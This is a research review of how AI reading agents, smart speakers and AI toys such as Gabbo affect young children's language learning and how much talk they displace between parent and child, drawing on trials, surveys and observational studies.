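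In dialogic reading, an adult stops during a story to ask the child questions and builds on the answers. *Comparing guided, dialogic, and sign language instruction* gives the sequence as prompt, evaluate, expand and repeat. For example, a father points to a picture and asks what it is, and his daughter says "boat". He tells her she's right, adds that it's a little red boat, and gets her to say "red boat". He can also prompt her to finish a sentence, recall what happened earlier, or connect the story to her own life.

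The method works fairly well when people use it. *Interactive Elaborative Storytelling* cites a meta-analysis that found gains of 0.42 standard deviations in general vocabulary and 0.59 in the words children can say. The method also worked with two-year-olds in an early experiment with middle-class parents, according to *Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling*.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Same benefits, different communication patterns*, programmed a small smart speaker to read this way. Its book was *Three Bears in a Boat*, in which three bears break their mother's blue seashell and sail off to find another. The speaker does the following at nine points in the story:

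1. It stops reading and asks a question. Six of the questions have answers in the text ("What did the bears break?"), and three ask the child to infer or summarise something.
2. It transcribes what the child says.
3. It sorts the answer into one of four groups: correct, incorrect, "I don't know", or anything else, including silence.
4. It gives the scripted feedback for that answer, often with an explanation, and goes on reading.

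Sorting the children's answers took a lot of preparation. When the researchers tried out a question about the weather in the story, they expected answers like "stormy" or "windy", but many children said it was scary, so the researchers added that answer to the software. After three rounds of testing with 20 children, the software sorted answers nearly as a person would. Few commercial products are likely to get this much work per question. Xu and colleagues mention a review of more than 500 voice apps, which found that many of those sold for language learning had no basis in research.

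### The agent against an adult with a script

The team tested the speaker on 90 children aged three to six at childcare centres in or near an American university. An adult read the book to one group without asking any questions. Another adult read it to a second group and asked the nine questions. The speaker read it to the third group and asked the same questions. Every child had the printed book to look at and answered questions about the story afterwards.

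*Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement* (Xu, Aubele, Vigil and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 117 children, including a fourth group who heard the speaker read without questions. These appear to be the original 90 children plus 27 more, because three of the four groups match the earlier ones in size and average vocabulary score, and the book and questions are the same. The paper is therefore probably not independent confirmation of the first trial.

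| Who read, and how | Children | Story comprehension (out of 23) | Share of five-second stretches in which the child talked about the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker, with questions | 33 | 11.6 | 13% |
| Adult, with questions | 31 | 11.2 | 18% |
| Adult, reading only | 26 | 9.9 | 9% |
| Speaker, reading only | 27 | 8.7 | 3% |

Questions raised comprehension by about half a standard deviation, and the researchers found no sign that it mattered who asked them.

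Because the adult and the speaker asked the same nine questions, the trial comes close to measuring v, the value of a machine exchange relative to a human one, at least for understanding a story. In the analysis of 117 children, questions from an adult raised comprehension by 0.38 standard deviations over an adult who only read, and questions from the speaker raised it by 0.34, which would put v at about 0.9. In the analysis of 90 children, the gains were 0.64 and 0.44, which would put v at about 0.7. The two papers used slightly different scoring and adjustments, and if the children are the same, those differences were enough to change the estimate considerably.

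The groups are also small. In the 90-child analysis, the true difference between adult and speaker could plausibly range from about 0.6 standard deviations in the adult's favour to 0.2 in the speaker's. The speaker's questions clearly help compared with when it reads straight through, but the trial can't show that they help as much as an adult's.

### Children say less to a machine

The two groups who answered questions differed more in how they talked than in what they understood. In the 90-child analysis, answers averaged 4.8 words with the adult and 4.0 with the speaker. The gap was almost zero on questions with answers in the text (3.2 words against 3.1) and wider on harder questions (7.8 against 5.8). Children who talked with the adult also used a wider range of words and kept closer to the question, but both groups got about as many answers right. The speaker's one advantage was that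 children spoke to it slightly more clearly.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the adult's presence encouraged children to try harder. An adult can look at a child while she works out how the bears searched for the shell, which may get her to say a few more words. A smart speaker can't look at her, but it could ask her to say more.

Children also said less to an agent than to a person in two studies that didn't involve books. *Comparing Children's Verbal Engagement with an Interactive Media Character and a Human*, a conference poster from April 2026, describes 77 children aged four to seven who answered questions while watching a video. They gave shorter answers to an AI agent than to a person, but answered as often and as accurately. In an earlier treasure-hunt experiment by Aeschlimann and colleagues, which the 117-child paper cites, preschoolers gave less information to a voice assistant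 than to an adult.

Children's unprompted talk differed even more. With an adult who asked no questions, children talked about the story in 9% of the five-second stretches, compared with 3% with the speaker. Over a 15-minute session, that is about 16 stretches compared with five.

Children also made more irrelevant remarks to adults than to the agent, such as saying they wanted a snack. Xu and colleagues think the agent may have helped partly by reducing these remarks, since children who made more of them understood the story less well. That is reasonable if the aim is to understand a story. For language in general, though, a child who breaks off to talk about snacks is starting a conversation, and presumably much of the talk recorded at home is of this kind. The v of 0.7 to 0.9 therefore probably overestimates what the exchanges do for a child's speaking.

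### Which children benefit

Suskind and others worry about families with little time to talk, whom a reading agent might also help most. In *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested such an agent with 148 children in Beijing, nearly six years old on average, from families with fewer resources. As in the American trial, a chatbot or a person read to the children, with or without dialogic questions.

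The chatbot's questions improved comprehension and word learning about as much as a person's did. But the children whose comprehension benefited were those who already had stronger language skills. Age and reading ability made no such difference. This finding weakens the hope that agents will help the children who are furthest behind.

The problem may lie more with the questions than with the chatbot. In the meta-analysis of human dialogic reading, children at risk of language difficulties also gained less than others, perhaps because questions that call for inference were too hard for them. An adult who isn't following a script can notice a blank look and ask something easier. The American trial found no link between language skill and benefit, but few children in the trial had weak language, and half scored at or above the 83rd percentile for vocabulary.

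A large language model could in principle make its questions easier when a child struggles, but it may not do so well enough. *Characterizing LLM-Empowered Personalized Story-Reading and Interaction for Children* (2025) reports that some users of StoryMate, a reading app built on such a model, said its questions seemed to come "from an adult's perspective" and used words too advanced for their children.

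Among older children, weaker readers may gain more. *Chatbot versus preservice teacher led reading in primary schools* compared reading with a chatbot, reading with a trainee teacher and reading independently among 127 pupils in China. The chatbot raised overall comprehension about as much as the trainees did, and particularly helped pupils with weaker reading skills. But these children could already read, and they probably had enough spoken language to follow the questions.

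### A script is not a parent

In the American trial, the adult compared with the speaker was a trained experimenter who followed the speaker's script. If a child asked a question or started a new topic, the experimenter gave a short answer or said "okay" and avoided taking the conversation further. This was good experimental design because the two groups differed only in who was talking, but it also removed most of what a parent could add. For example, if the bears' boat reminded a boy of the ferry he took to his grandmother's, his mother, who was on it too, might spend five minutes talking with him about the trip, while the experimenter would have said "okay" and gone on with the story.

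Many parents, however, read a story straight through, especially at the end of a long day. The adult who only read is a better comparison for them, and children understood the story better with the speaker that asked questions than with that adult. They also talked about the story more often with the speaker (13% of stretches against 9%), although that difference could be due to chance. An agent that equals a scripted adult may therefore be worse than some parents and better than others, and only a trial with real parents can show how often each is true.

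In *Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* (2025), Xiao, Zou and colleagues randomly assigned 67 children aged five to eight, who were learning English as a foreign language, to read an e-book with either a parent or an agent built on a large language model.

| Outcome | Who did better |
|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | Agent |
| Vocabulary learned | About the same |
| Retelling the story | About the same |
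| Attention and active participation | Agent |
| Emotional involvement in the story | Parent |
| Talk about the story | Parent |

The results for comprehension, vocabulary and retelling held on both immediate and later tests. This is more impressive than matching an experimenter, but the comparison favoured the agent. The book was in English, which many of the parents probably didn't speak well. The researchers also designed the agent to ask dialogic questions, while they describe what the parents did as traditional shared reading. Parents reading in the family's own language, with some coaching in dialogic reading, would be a more demanding comparison.

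Even with these advantages, children said less about the story with the agent than with their parents. This may not matter much for a five-year-old learning English, since most of her conversation is in another language. It would matter more if the same agent took over bedtime reading in the language she speaks at home.

A smaller study suggests that the parent's advantage depends on age. In *AI vs. Parent*, a conference poster from April 2026, ten children aged 3.7 to 7.7 years learned early literacy skills at home from both a language-model agent and a parent. Over six weeks and 150 sessions, the agent and the parents followed the lesson plans about equally closely. Younger children learned more with their parents, while older ones learned as much or more with the agent. Ten children are too few to establish at what age this changes, or whether it changes at all, but the result fits the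 earlier argument that a voice alone is more useful to a child who can already talk about things that aren't in front of them.

### Weeks instead of one session

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments in which each child heard one book once. Programmes that teach adults dialogic reading typically run for four to eight weeks, which gives children's general language time to improve. Trials of conversational agents have only recently begun to last that long.

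The largest of these experiments, *We are stronger together* (Zeng, Geng and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 203 Chinese kindergarteners, just over five years old on average, to four groups that read storybooks about maths for four weeks. Some children read with a parent who asked dialogic questions, some with a robot that asked them, and some with both together. In the fourth group, parents read without the questions. The researchers tested the children's numeracy and mathematical language (words such as those for quantity and comparison).

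Children who read with the robot alone improved in mathematical language and kept the gain at a later test, but their numeracy didn't improve. Those who read with a parent and the robot together gained the most on both, and these gains also lasted. The results seem to favor keeping a parent involved, but the comparison can't separate the parent's effect from that of a research assistant who secretly operated the robot from elsewhere during the joint sessions.

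In *ELLA* (2026), Antony, Cao and colleagues left a storytelling robot in the homes of ten children aged four to six for eight days. The robot ran on a large language model without an operator. Parents chose four words for it to teach, such as "clumsy" or "perseverance", and in each story it used the word it was teaching about seven times. The children recognised an average of 0.2 of their four words beforehand and 2.8 afterwards.

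That is a large gain, but there was no comparison group, and some of it is probably luck. Picture vocabulary tests like this one usually offer four pictures for each word, so a child who knows none of the four words will get one right on average by guessing. Children who started with almost none right would therefore tend to improve by nearly one word on a second test, even if the robot had taught them nothing.

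The recordings also show that an open-ended agent can fail badly at responding contingently to a child. After a story about a pink axolotl with gumption, a four-year-old called Sarah asked the robot to wait while she fetched her own toy axolotl. It kept asking about gumption while she was out of the room, and when she came back and held up the toy, it defined the word again. At other times the robot told children that a correct answer was wrong, or said goodbye and shut down after they asked for another story. One boy concluded that "she doesn't want to talk to me."

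ELLA couldn't tell speakers apart, so families hushed siblings, asked them to play elsewhere or moved the robot into a bedroom. All of these reduce the talk around a child during a session, and a vocabulary test wouldn't detect the loss. But the robot may also have prompted some conversation later. When Sarah's parent was reading her a book about a girl who kept trying, and asked what that was called, Sarah answered, "Perseverance...and gumption!"

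These are anecdotes, and nobody counted either kind of exchange. None of these trials measured how much parents talked with their children after a session, or whether families that owned such an agent still read together as often. They therefore provide almost no evidence about d, the human exchanges lost, which the formula for net effect requires along with v. They also didn't test whether months with an agent improve a child's general language as much as months of reading with an adult. None included toddlers. The youngest child in the American trial was 37 months old, while the Denver recordings showed the clearest link between conversation and later language at 18 to 24 months.

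Klingenstein's *Harvard Graduate School of Education* announces a grant for Ying Xu to run what the funder calls the first empirical study of how AI companions affect young children and their caregivers. Xu plans to use behavioural assessments, observations of play, interviews with children and reports from parents. These should show how a child behaves with the toy, but without day-long recordings they will be a poor measure of how much family talk it displaces.

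### Whom children believe

Children may not learn much from a machine if they doubt what it says, and may stop asking people if they prefer its answers. Psychologists study this with selective trust experiments, in which children find out whether an informant is reliable and then decide whether to accept what it tells them.

In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) tested 180 Chinese preschoolers, about four years old on average. Each child met a voice assistant, a robot or a person that was either accurate or inaccurate, and then had the chance to learn new words from that source. The children accepted words from the accurate devices and rejected words from the inaccurate ones, but they tended to trust even the people who had made mistakes.

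Four-year-olds can therefore treat a machine as a source of words, and they judge it by how accurate it has been. This is sensible, but it protects them only from errors they can recognise. For example, a child has good reason to doubt a toy that calls a cup a shoe, but will probably believe one that says whales are fish.

Other experiments disagree on whether children trust machines more than people. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes an online study in which 111 children watched videos of robots and people and favoured the robots. MIT Technology Review's *Why kids don't trust Alexa* reports that Chinese children aged five to eight overwhelmingly believed a teacher over the internet on questions such as how long Mars takes to orbit the sun, even when the teacher was wrong. The results may differ partly because a child's own teacher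 has an authority that a stranger in a video lacks.

*How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* cites a small study in which about 30 five- and six-year-olds learned about obscure animals. The children directed more of their questions to a smart speaker than to a person, but they were no more likely to endorse its answers. Asking a device could displace talk with a parent whether or not the child believes the reply.

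Children seem to ask devices about different things as they get older. *Is the Device Always Right?* (Girouard, 2021) introduced children to an unfamiliar voice assistant. Four- and five-year-olds trusted it for personal information about the researcher, which it had no obvious way of knowing, and thought of it as more like a person. Seven- and eight-year-olds trusted it for facts about science and culture. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), Girouard and Gelman write that by age seven children often prefer technology to teachers, friends and other people for facts and for predictions about the future.

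If children act on that preference at home, substitution is likely to grow as they get better at using the devices. By then they have learned most of their basic grammar, so losing a conversation about volcanoes probably harms them less than it would harm a two-year-old. Substitution is a greater concern in the preschool years. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* reports that preschoolers ask over 76 information-seeking questions an hour. That must describe unusually talkative hours, since the Australian three-year-olds averaged only about 44 conversational turns of any kind an hour. If a quarter of those questions went to a device instead of a parent, the child would lose at least 19 human exchanges in such an hour.

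## Smart speakers and AI toys observed in use

The trials of reading agents measured what children learn from a machine when researchers decide how they use it, but at home families make that decision. Smart speakers are the best place to start because many families have had one for years, while generative AI toys are so new that most studies of them cover only a few play sessions.

### A speaker arrives

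For *Parenting with Alexa* (2020), Beneteau, Boone and colleagues put an Amazon Echo Dot in the homes of 10 families for four weeks. None of the families had owned such a speaker before, according to the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Alexa, Let's Work on Your Communication Skills*. The researchers interviewed each family before and after, and recorded parents and children using the speaker. According to the researchers, the speaker affected family life by fostering communication, disrupting access and augmenting parenting.

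The first effect came mostly from the speaker's failures. When it didn't understand a young child, a parent would suggest another way to put the question, according to a summary of the study in *A New Family Member or Just Another Digital Interface?* (Mascheroni, 2024). This extra conversation between parent and child lowers d, the number of human exchanges lost. It also gives the child a good reason to speak clearly.

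The extra talk may not last, however. In *He Is Just Like Me*, Garg and Sengupta (2020) interviewed 18 families and examined the logs from their Google Home speakers. Parents coached their children only until the children could manage alone. The children learned to do this by raising their voices, repeating themselves and using shorter sentences. With speakers that run on large language models, parents will probably coach less from the start, because they won't need to help when the speaker understands the child the first time.

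"Disrupting access" refers to fights over the speaker. Children tried to take control of it, sometimes just to annoy their parents. These fights are unpleasant, but they involve talking.

Parents used the speaker as a neutral third party, setting timers so that children would share toys and alarms to enforce bedtime. Some parents thought their children obeyed Alexa more readily than people, though Erin Beneteau, who led the study, warns in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Parenting with Alexa While the Family is at Home* that this may have been because the device was new. A timer or alarm probably prevents some arguments, but a child who argues to stay up five more minutes is also practising language.

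Beneteau, who is also a speech-language pathologist, concludes that speakers "do not replace parenting tasks". The same article suggests that parents who need a break can have the speaker read stories, sing songs and tell jokes to their children. A speaker doing that is an AI caregiver by the definition used here. Her conclusion is fair if it means that the speaker didn't take over any part of parenting completely, but parents and children could still talk less, for example if a parent who usually reads the bedtime story lets the speaker do it some nights.

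The study could almost have measured such a loss. It had interviews from before and after the speaker arrived and audio from the home, but the audio covered only talk with the speaker. Garg and Sengupta relied on interviews and logs, and Mascheroni's own study relied on interviews. None of these studies recorded how much parents talked to their children both before and after getting a speaker.

### Twenty families in Milan

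In a longer study, Mascheroni's team visited 20 families in and around Milan three times between late 2021 and early 2023. Each family had at least one child aged eight or younger. Nine families owned and used a smart speaker, either throughout the study or by its end. Two others gave theirs up, and in two more the children had access to one only at their father's home.

One mother, Petra, used her smart speaker much as critics of AI caregivers would expect. She put on audio stories when she needed to relax or needed her four-year-old to keep still, a use Mascheroni calls a "digital babysitter". Petra was proud that her son could ask for the *Moana* soundtrack by himself, and he had taken over asking Google about the weather each morning from her. Taking over the weather question probably didn't reduce how much they talked. Sometimes Petra suggested that they ask Google together, an exchange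 they might not have had without the speaker.

Another mother, Letizia, bought an Echo so that her five-year-old son would stop using her phone to play music. Within a few months she had hidden it in a drawer. She and her son had fought constantly over the music, and he had started giving her orders the way he did with Alexa. She was also unsettled that he talked to the speaker as if another person were in the house. Her son wanted to flush Alexa down the toilet because it kept playing the wrong songs.

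Mascheroni found that smart speakers mostly complemented families' existing media use and seldom replaced any of it. Audio stories, for example, didn't necessarily push out books or YouTube. But a family could keep all its old media habits and still talk less, so this finding isn't good evidence against the displacement of talk. The parents had also volunteered partly to get advice about their children's media use, so they may have been warier of the speaker than most.

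Conversations with the speaker were short and became rarer as the novelty wore off, which is Mascheroni's more useful finding on displacement. One six-year-old began by asking Alexa to name the biggest animal in the world, but later he and his mother asked it such questions only occasionally, for fun. Mascheroni cites an earlier American study by Lopatovska and colleagues that also found that use declined. This decline is the opposite of the "mission creep" that the Sharkeys feared.

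The decline may not occur with newer devices, though. Families told Mascheroni that the speakers misunderstood them and had little to offer. A speaker that can hold a proper conversation might keep a child's interest longer. Italian speech recognition may also have been worse than English at the time.

### How often children use a speaker alone

Mascheroni cites surveys showing that the share of American families with young children who owned a smart speaker rose from 9% in 2017 to 41% in 2020. By then, 23% of American two- to four-year-olds were using one by themselves. In Italy, 46% of parents of young children owned one in 2020, and 43% of those surveyed about their use said that it told their children bedtime stories. The bedtime figure matters because parents usually talk a lot with their children when they read them a story, but the survey doesn't show whether the speaker replaced the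 parent or told a second story after the parent had left the room.

Ownership says little about use. Wald, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Google family home*, surveyed 370 Dutch parents in May and June 2024. Each had a child aged three to eight and had owned a speaker with Google Assistant for at least six months, long enough for the novelty to wear off. About three in ten Dutch families with young children own a smart speaker. The parents reported how often they, their child, and the two of them together used it for four purposes. Numbering the six possible answers from 1 to 6 gives these averages:

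| Purpose | Parent alone | Child alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help around the home, such as timers and lights | 3.97 | 3.21 | 3.29 |
| Entertainment, such as music and stories | 3.91 | 3.34 | 3.48 |
| Information | 3.33 | 2.84 | 2.92 |
| Communication, such as calls and small talk | 2.60 | 2.37 | 2.43 |

On this scale, 3 means two or three times a month and 4 means weekly. The average child therefore used the speaker alone for entertainment somewhat less than once a week, and used it slightly more often with a parent.

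Google advertises its speakers as a "partner in parenting" that may bring "precious moments of peace and quiet". Most of these families made little use of their speakers. The largest group, 31%, were light users. Only 8% were heavy users, who used the speaker daily for all four purposes and whose children used it both alone and with their parents.

A rough calculation shows how little talk such use could displace. If a child uses the speaker alone for an hour once a week, and each hour displaces 20 exchanges with adults (the invented but plausible figure from earlier), the child loses 20 of the roughly 5,000 weekly exchanges that the Australian recordings would suggest for a three-year-old. Even an hour every day would displace less than 3%. The survey counted occasions, not minutes, and parents may not notice every time a child talks to the speaker. But weekly use would have to displace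 many times more exchanges than this to matter much for language.

These figures describe older smart speakers. Large language models have since moved voice assistants beyond a limited set of exchanges, according to *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026). Young children also use other AI products. In a Common Sense Media survey of 1,578 American parents of children aged eight or younger, described in THE Journal's *Research* (2025), 29% said their child had used AI for school-related learning. Of the parents whose children had used AI, 55% thought it had made no difference to how well the child understood the material.

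### Preschoolers with Gabbo

The University of Cambridge's AI in the Early Years project is the closest study so far of children under about five playing with a generative AI toy. It focused on highly disadvantaged areas of London. The university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how the researchers filmed 14 children at children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy made by the American company Curio. They then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the child talk. They also surveyed early years staff and held workshops with them and with 19 leaders of children's charities.

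The toy often failed to give a contingent response. When a three-year-old told it, "I'm sad," Gabbo misheard, answered that it was "a happy little bot", and asked what to talk about next. When another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said, "I can't open the present," and changed the subject. A parent would probably have pretended to tear off the paper and asked what was inside, and the child would have had to think of something. Pretend play gives children a lot of practice talking about things that aren't there, so a toy that is bad at it misses one of the better chances to help a preschooler's language.

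Gabbo also responded poorly to affection. When a five-year-old told it "I love you", it replied with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". This reply, presumably produced by a safety feature, was no use to a child. Several of the children still hugged and kissed the toy or said they loved it. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, worries that children may start telling such a toy about their feelings instead of telling an adult, and get no comfort from either. The filmed sessions show that the toy can respond badly to a sad child, but they don't show that children stop going to their parents when they are sad.

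Gabbo also mistook parents' voices for the child's, sometimes failed to respond to children who interrupted it, and worked poorly when several people played together. A conversational toy that confuses voices gives parents even more reason to stay quiet than the electronic toys in Sosa's study did, because anything they say may trigger a wrong response. Families with the storytelling robot ELLA had the same problem. A toy that works best with one child in a quiet room encourages parents to leave the child alone with it, whatever its maker intends.

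Most of the parents and educators nevertheless thought that AI toys could help children learn to communicate, and one parent said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026) lists support for language among the study's findings. It is a summary by CHIA, an AI centre that Jenny Gibson, another of the researchers, co-directs. The university's fuller account presents this benefit as the view of some of the early years staff, who thought that the toys could eventually help. Their opinion is worth something because they work with young children every day, but it isn't evidence that Gabbo helped any child learn language.

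The researchers kept the study to fourteen children so that they could watch each one closely. The sample is large enough to show that a failure happens and how an exchange goes wrong from one turn to the next, but too small to show how common most failures are. A problem that affected one child in ten would have nearly a one in four chance of not appearing in a group that size. A filmed play session at a children's centre also can't show how much a family talks after three months with the toy at home. Some of the failures may disappear as companies improve their software, but the question of whether the toy displaces talk with parents would remain, and might become more pressing if Gabbo became a better companion.

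### Arguing with a stuffed animal

Older children resisted the toys more. Dangol and colleagues held two sessions at the University of Washington in October 2025 with eight children aged 6 to 11, who played with Gabbo and two other Curio toys, Grem and Grok, in small groups with adult researchers. The children already knew the adults from other design projects, so they were probably more willing than most children to criticise a product.

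The children began by asking the toys for their names, birthdays and favourite colours, and three squealed when a toy said that its favourite number was seven. Then the conversations started to break down. A girl called Nina asked the toy Grem for a story and told it to continue, but it either said nothing or asked what she would like to do today. She shook it, asked if it was awake, and eventually concluded, "Yeah, this thing does not work."

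A boy called Elias wanted his toy to stop talking, so he told it to go to bed, then asked if it could "go to bed for like two seconds". The toy would shut down only if he said "go to sleep", and he complained afterwards that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times".

These exchanges are relevant to the argument about friction. The children in Li and colleagues' study often went along with an AI storyteller's misunderstandings, but the children in Washington tried hard to correct the toy's. They repeated themselves, spoke louder, changed their wording, used the toy's name and announced that it was under arrest. The difference may be that a child can ignore a misunderstood detail in a story but has to respond to a toy that won't stop talking.

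The children may not have learned much from these attempts, though. Elias's different ways of saying "go to sleep" were all good English that any adult would have understood, but the toy responded only when he found the right command. It is more useful to learn which explanation works for a person, as a child does when a parent misunderstands. Two of the boys said Alexa was better than their toy because it interrupted less and answered faster.

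Much of the talk in the room was between people. A boy called Logan said, "We know three things about it," and a girl called Ivy corrected him, saying they knew four, including that the toy had never heard of Taylor Swift. Two or three children shared each toy, and its oddities gave them something to discuss. The same toy might prompt much less talk between people if an only child used it in a bedroom.

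By the end, according to UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026), some children disliked the toys enough to call them "evil" and joke about dumping them at sea. Jason Yip, one of the researchers, said that nobody knows how long children will want to play with such toys. If they get bored as quickly as Mascheroni's families did with their speakers, the displacement problem will mostly go away without intervention. But the Washington children were well above the age at which lost talk matters most, and a three-year-old may be more tolerant of the toys' faults.

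### What children ask of an AI version of their own toy

*If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) examined much more conversation. In a two-week summer programme at five American schools, 76 children aged seven to nine each brought in a favourite toy and designed a chatbot version of it on a website. They chose its job, personality and rules, then talked or typed to it.

| Job the child gave the toy | Children (of 71) |
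|---|---|
| Helping or looking after people | 29 |
| Company and emotional support | 16 |
| Play, entertainment and adventure | 16 |
| Fantastical powers, such as freezing time | 8 |
| Unclear | 2 |

More of the children wanted a toy that helps or cares than one that plays. The most popular category included tidying up and homework as well as protecting people, so not all of them were designing a caregiver. Companies that sell AI toys as helpful friends are using an idea that children can have themselves. However, the worksheets asked about the toy's "special job", which may have steered some children towards usefulness.

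In about 61% of their messages, the children were testing the toy. They asked who it was, what it knew and what it could do, and about half of the children who sent messages checked whether it remembered things. One child told the toy, "my name is Isabella your name is Mia," and came back the next day to ask its name, which was still Mia. Others asked whether the toy liked them. These emotional tests made up only 4% of all the tests, but 24 of the 68 children tried at least one.

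The children tested the chatbot so much that they seem to have been treating it as something new to investigate, as they might at first with a toy at home. The testing also reflects the lessons, in which teachers taught the children to check the chatbot's answers against *The Very Hungry Caterpillar* and, on one day, the software deliberately put errors into some answers. We can't tell from this how children would talk to the same chatbot after two months of using it, when they already knew what it could do.

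The researchers found 58 episodes in which the toy didn't behave as the child expected, most often because it failed to recall or contradicted something about itself. The children corrected the toy or explained again in 48 of these episodes and gave up in only five. A typical correction was "Your name is Will," which is closer to how people repair misunderstandings than shouting a command such as "go to sleep."

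These numbers probably overstate how persistent children are. The researchers counted an episode only when they had visible evidence of what the child had expected, such as the child's own objection, so they were more likely to miss a child who noticed a mistake but said nothing. The 58 episodes also came from just 30 of the children.

### Who buys AI toys, and what for

The best figures on ownership come from *AI in the Toy Box* (Robb and Mann, 2026), a report on a poll for Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families. The poll surveyed 1,004 American parents of children aged eight or younger in the first week of December 2025. Of those with children aged four or younger, 12% already owned an AI toy, compared with 19% of those with five- to eight-year-olds. In total, 49% owned one or were considering one.

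The true share with a *generative* AI toy may have been lower, because the survey excluded Alexa and Siri but asked about "smart" toys and robots in general, some of which run on fixed scripts. However, the survey took place three weeks before Christmas, so the share may have risen soon afterward.

Among Black parents, 78% had bought or were considering an AI toy, compared with 61% of Hispanic parents and 36% of White parents. Parents with lower incomes were also more interested in buying one in future. These differences fit Suskind's fear that AI will become the affordable substitute for human attention, but they fit equally well with parents wanting to give their children an educational advantage.

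Parents mostly say they want the toys for learning. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) cites the poll as finding that 70% called helping their child learn extremely or very important, and 23% were likely to use an AI toy in place of screen time. The second figure matters for displacement because a toy that replaces solitary viewing takes away little human talk.

Far fewer parents want an AI toy to be a companion for their child. Robb and Mann found that 19% wanted this at least somewhat, while 56% did not. The share who wanted it was 48% among parents whose children used an AI toy every day and 12% among those whose children didn't use one. Because the poll was taken only once, it can't show whether parents warm to the idea as they watch their child enjoy the toy, which would be a mild form of mission creep, or whether parents who already liked the idea let their children use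 the toy more.

Nearly two-thirds of parents thought that AI toys would cut into traditional play such as blocks, dolls and drawing, and 79% were concerned about setting limits, according to a press release from Common Sense Media (2026). How much this would reduce talk between parents and children depends on whether a parent usually joins in the play.

### Product tests

Common Sense Media's own researchers also tested three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, using accounts set to ages 6 to 13. It concluded that the toys "stand in for human interaction" by being always available, responding personally and presenting themselves as friends. It advises against them for children aged five and under. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that the toys may tell children they love them, remember past conversations and ask about a child's day.

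These tests are good evidence of how the toys behave. When a toy asks a child how nursery went, it asks what a parent would normally ask at dinner. The child may answer the parent too, or may feel that she has already told someone.

The tests are much weaker evidence about what the toys replace. Common Sense Media says its testing "confirmed" parents' concern about traditional play, because time with AI toys replaces hands-on play. But the testers were adults posing as children, so they couldn't observe what a child would have been doing instead. The best-known result, that 27% of the toys' responses were inappropriate for children, also calls for caution. The testers deliberately raised sensitive topics, so the rate in ordinary play could be much lower. Only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate, though another 33% weren't sure,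 presumably because they hadn't been listening.

According to the assessment, some toys that companies promote as always-available companions limit free use to 30 hours a month, or about an hour a day. By the earlier calculation, that much use up to age four would lower a child's language test score by only about a quarter of a point, but a subscription that removed the limit would make heavier use possible.

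### Keeping a child busy

How much talk an AI toy displaces depends heavily on how often parents use it to keep a child busy while they do something else. In interviews for *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026), ten American parents of children aged 4 to 15 discussed a hypothetical AI play partner. Four pictured it occupying their children while they did other things. One called it "a parent aid where we can actually try to get something done", and another thought it would be better than putting on YouTube.

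Eight of the ten parents also feared that it would compete with human contact. The parent who wanted to get something done also worried about a robot becoming a child's best friend, and said, "We want our children to share their thoughts with us as well." Parents can want half an hour's peace without wanting to be replaced, but the interviews can't show which wish they would act on during a busy evening.

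Half of the parents thought that AI might lead them to play with their children *more*. Several found pretend play exhausting, and one admitted trying to avoid it because it took so much imagination and silliness. The parents imagined an AI that would suggest a story when they ran out of ideas, or play a character in a game for the whole family. AI used this way would start conversations between parent and child instead of replacing them. It would also avoid Gabbo's main weakness, since the parent could open the imaginary present.

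The parents were responding hypothetically, to a description and some storyboards. Nine of the ten had graduate or professional degrees, and families with less help and less money may have to choose between an AI toy and no break at all.

None of these studies measured how often parents leave a child alone with an AI toy. The Dutch survey comes closest, with data on children's use without a parent, but it covered speakers. Dangol and colleagues obtained transcripts of the children's conversations from Curio's own app, so the company can probably tell how long children talk to its toys and at what times of day, including whether use peaks when parents are likely to be making dinner. Its records wouldn't show whether a parent was with the child, or what the two would have said to each other if the toy had been off.

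## Co-use prompts and other design limits

If an AI toy reduces talk by letting parents step away, its designers could try to bring them back with co-use prompts, which are cues that invite the adult to join in or send the child to the adult. A prompt that works lowers d, the number of human exchanges lost in the earlier formula, and may even make it negative. Most of the prompts that researchers have tested are in reading software, with the parent already beside the child. These studies can show whether a prompt gets a parent and child to talk more, but not whether it would bring back a parent who has stepped away.

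### A rabbit that asks questions

Lin, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2022), in *What color are the fish's scales?*, tested a phone app with a cartoon rabbit called Floppy. It works with an ordinary printed book:

1. The parent presses a start button and reads aloud while the app transcribes the words.
2. When the software recognises a marker word from a particular page, a chime sounds.
3. Floppy asks a question that the developers wrote for that page, such as whether the child remembers sharing something with a friend.
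4. The parent and child talk about it, or ignore it and read on.

Floppy can't reply to the child's answer, so the parent has to. The smart speaker in the American reading trial judged each answer and explained it, which left an adult with little to add. A child who can't read also can't use Floppy alone, because nobody would say the marker words.

In the pilot, 18 parents and their four- to six-year-olds read *The Rainbow Fish* with the app at home, in 24 sessions over several weeks. Of their 189 conversations about the book, 125 began with a question from Floppy, the app's rabbit, 40 were started by parents and 24 by children. Parents led 63% of the conversations, either by starting them or by repeating Floppy's question before the child answered. Children led 15.3%, and the parent and Floppy jointly led 7.4%. In the remaining 14.3%, the child answered Floppy and the parent asked nothing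 further. Most parents therefore took over Floppy's questions, though the share of conversations that parents led ranged from 17% in one family to 100% in four others.

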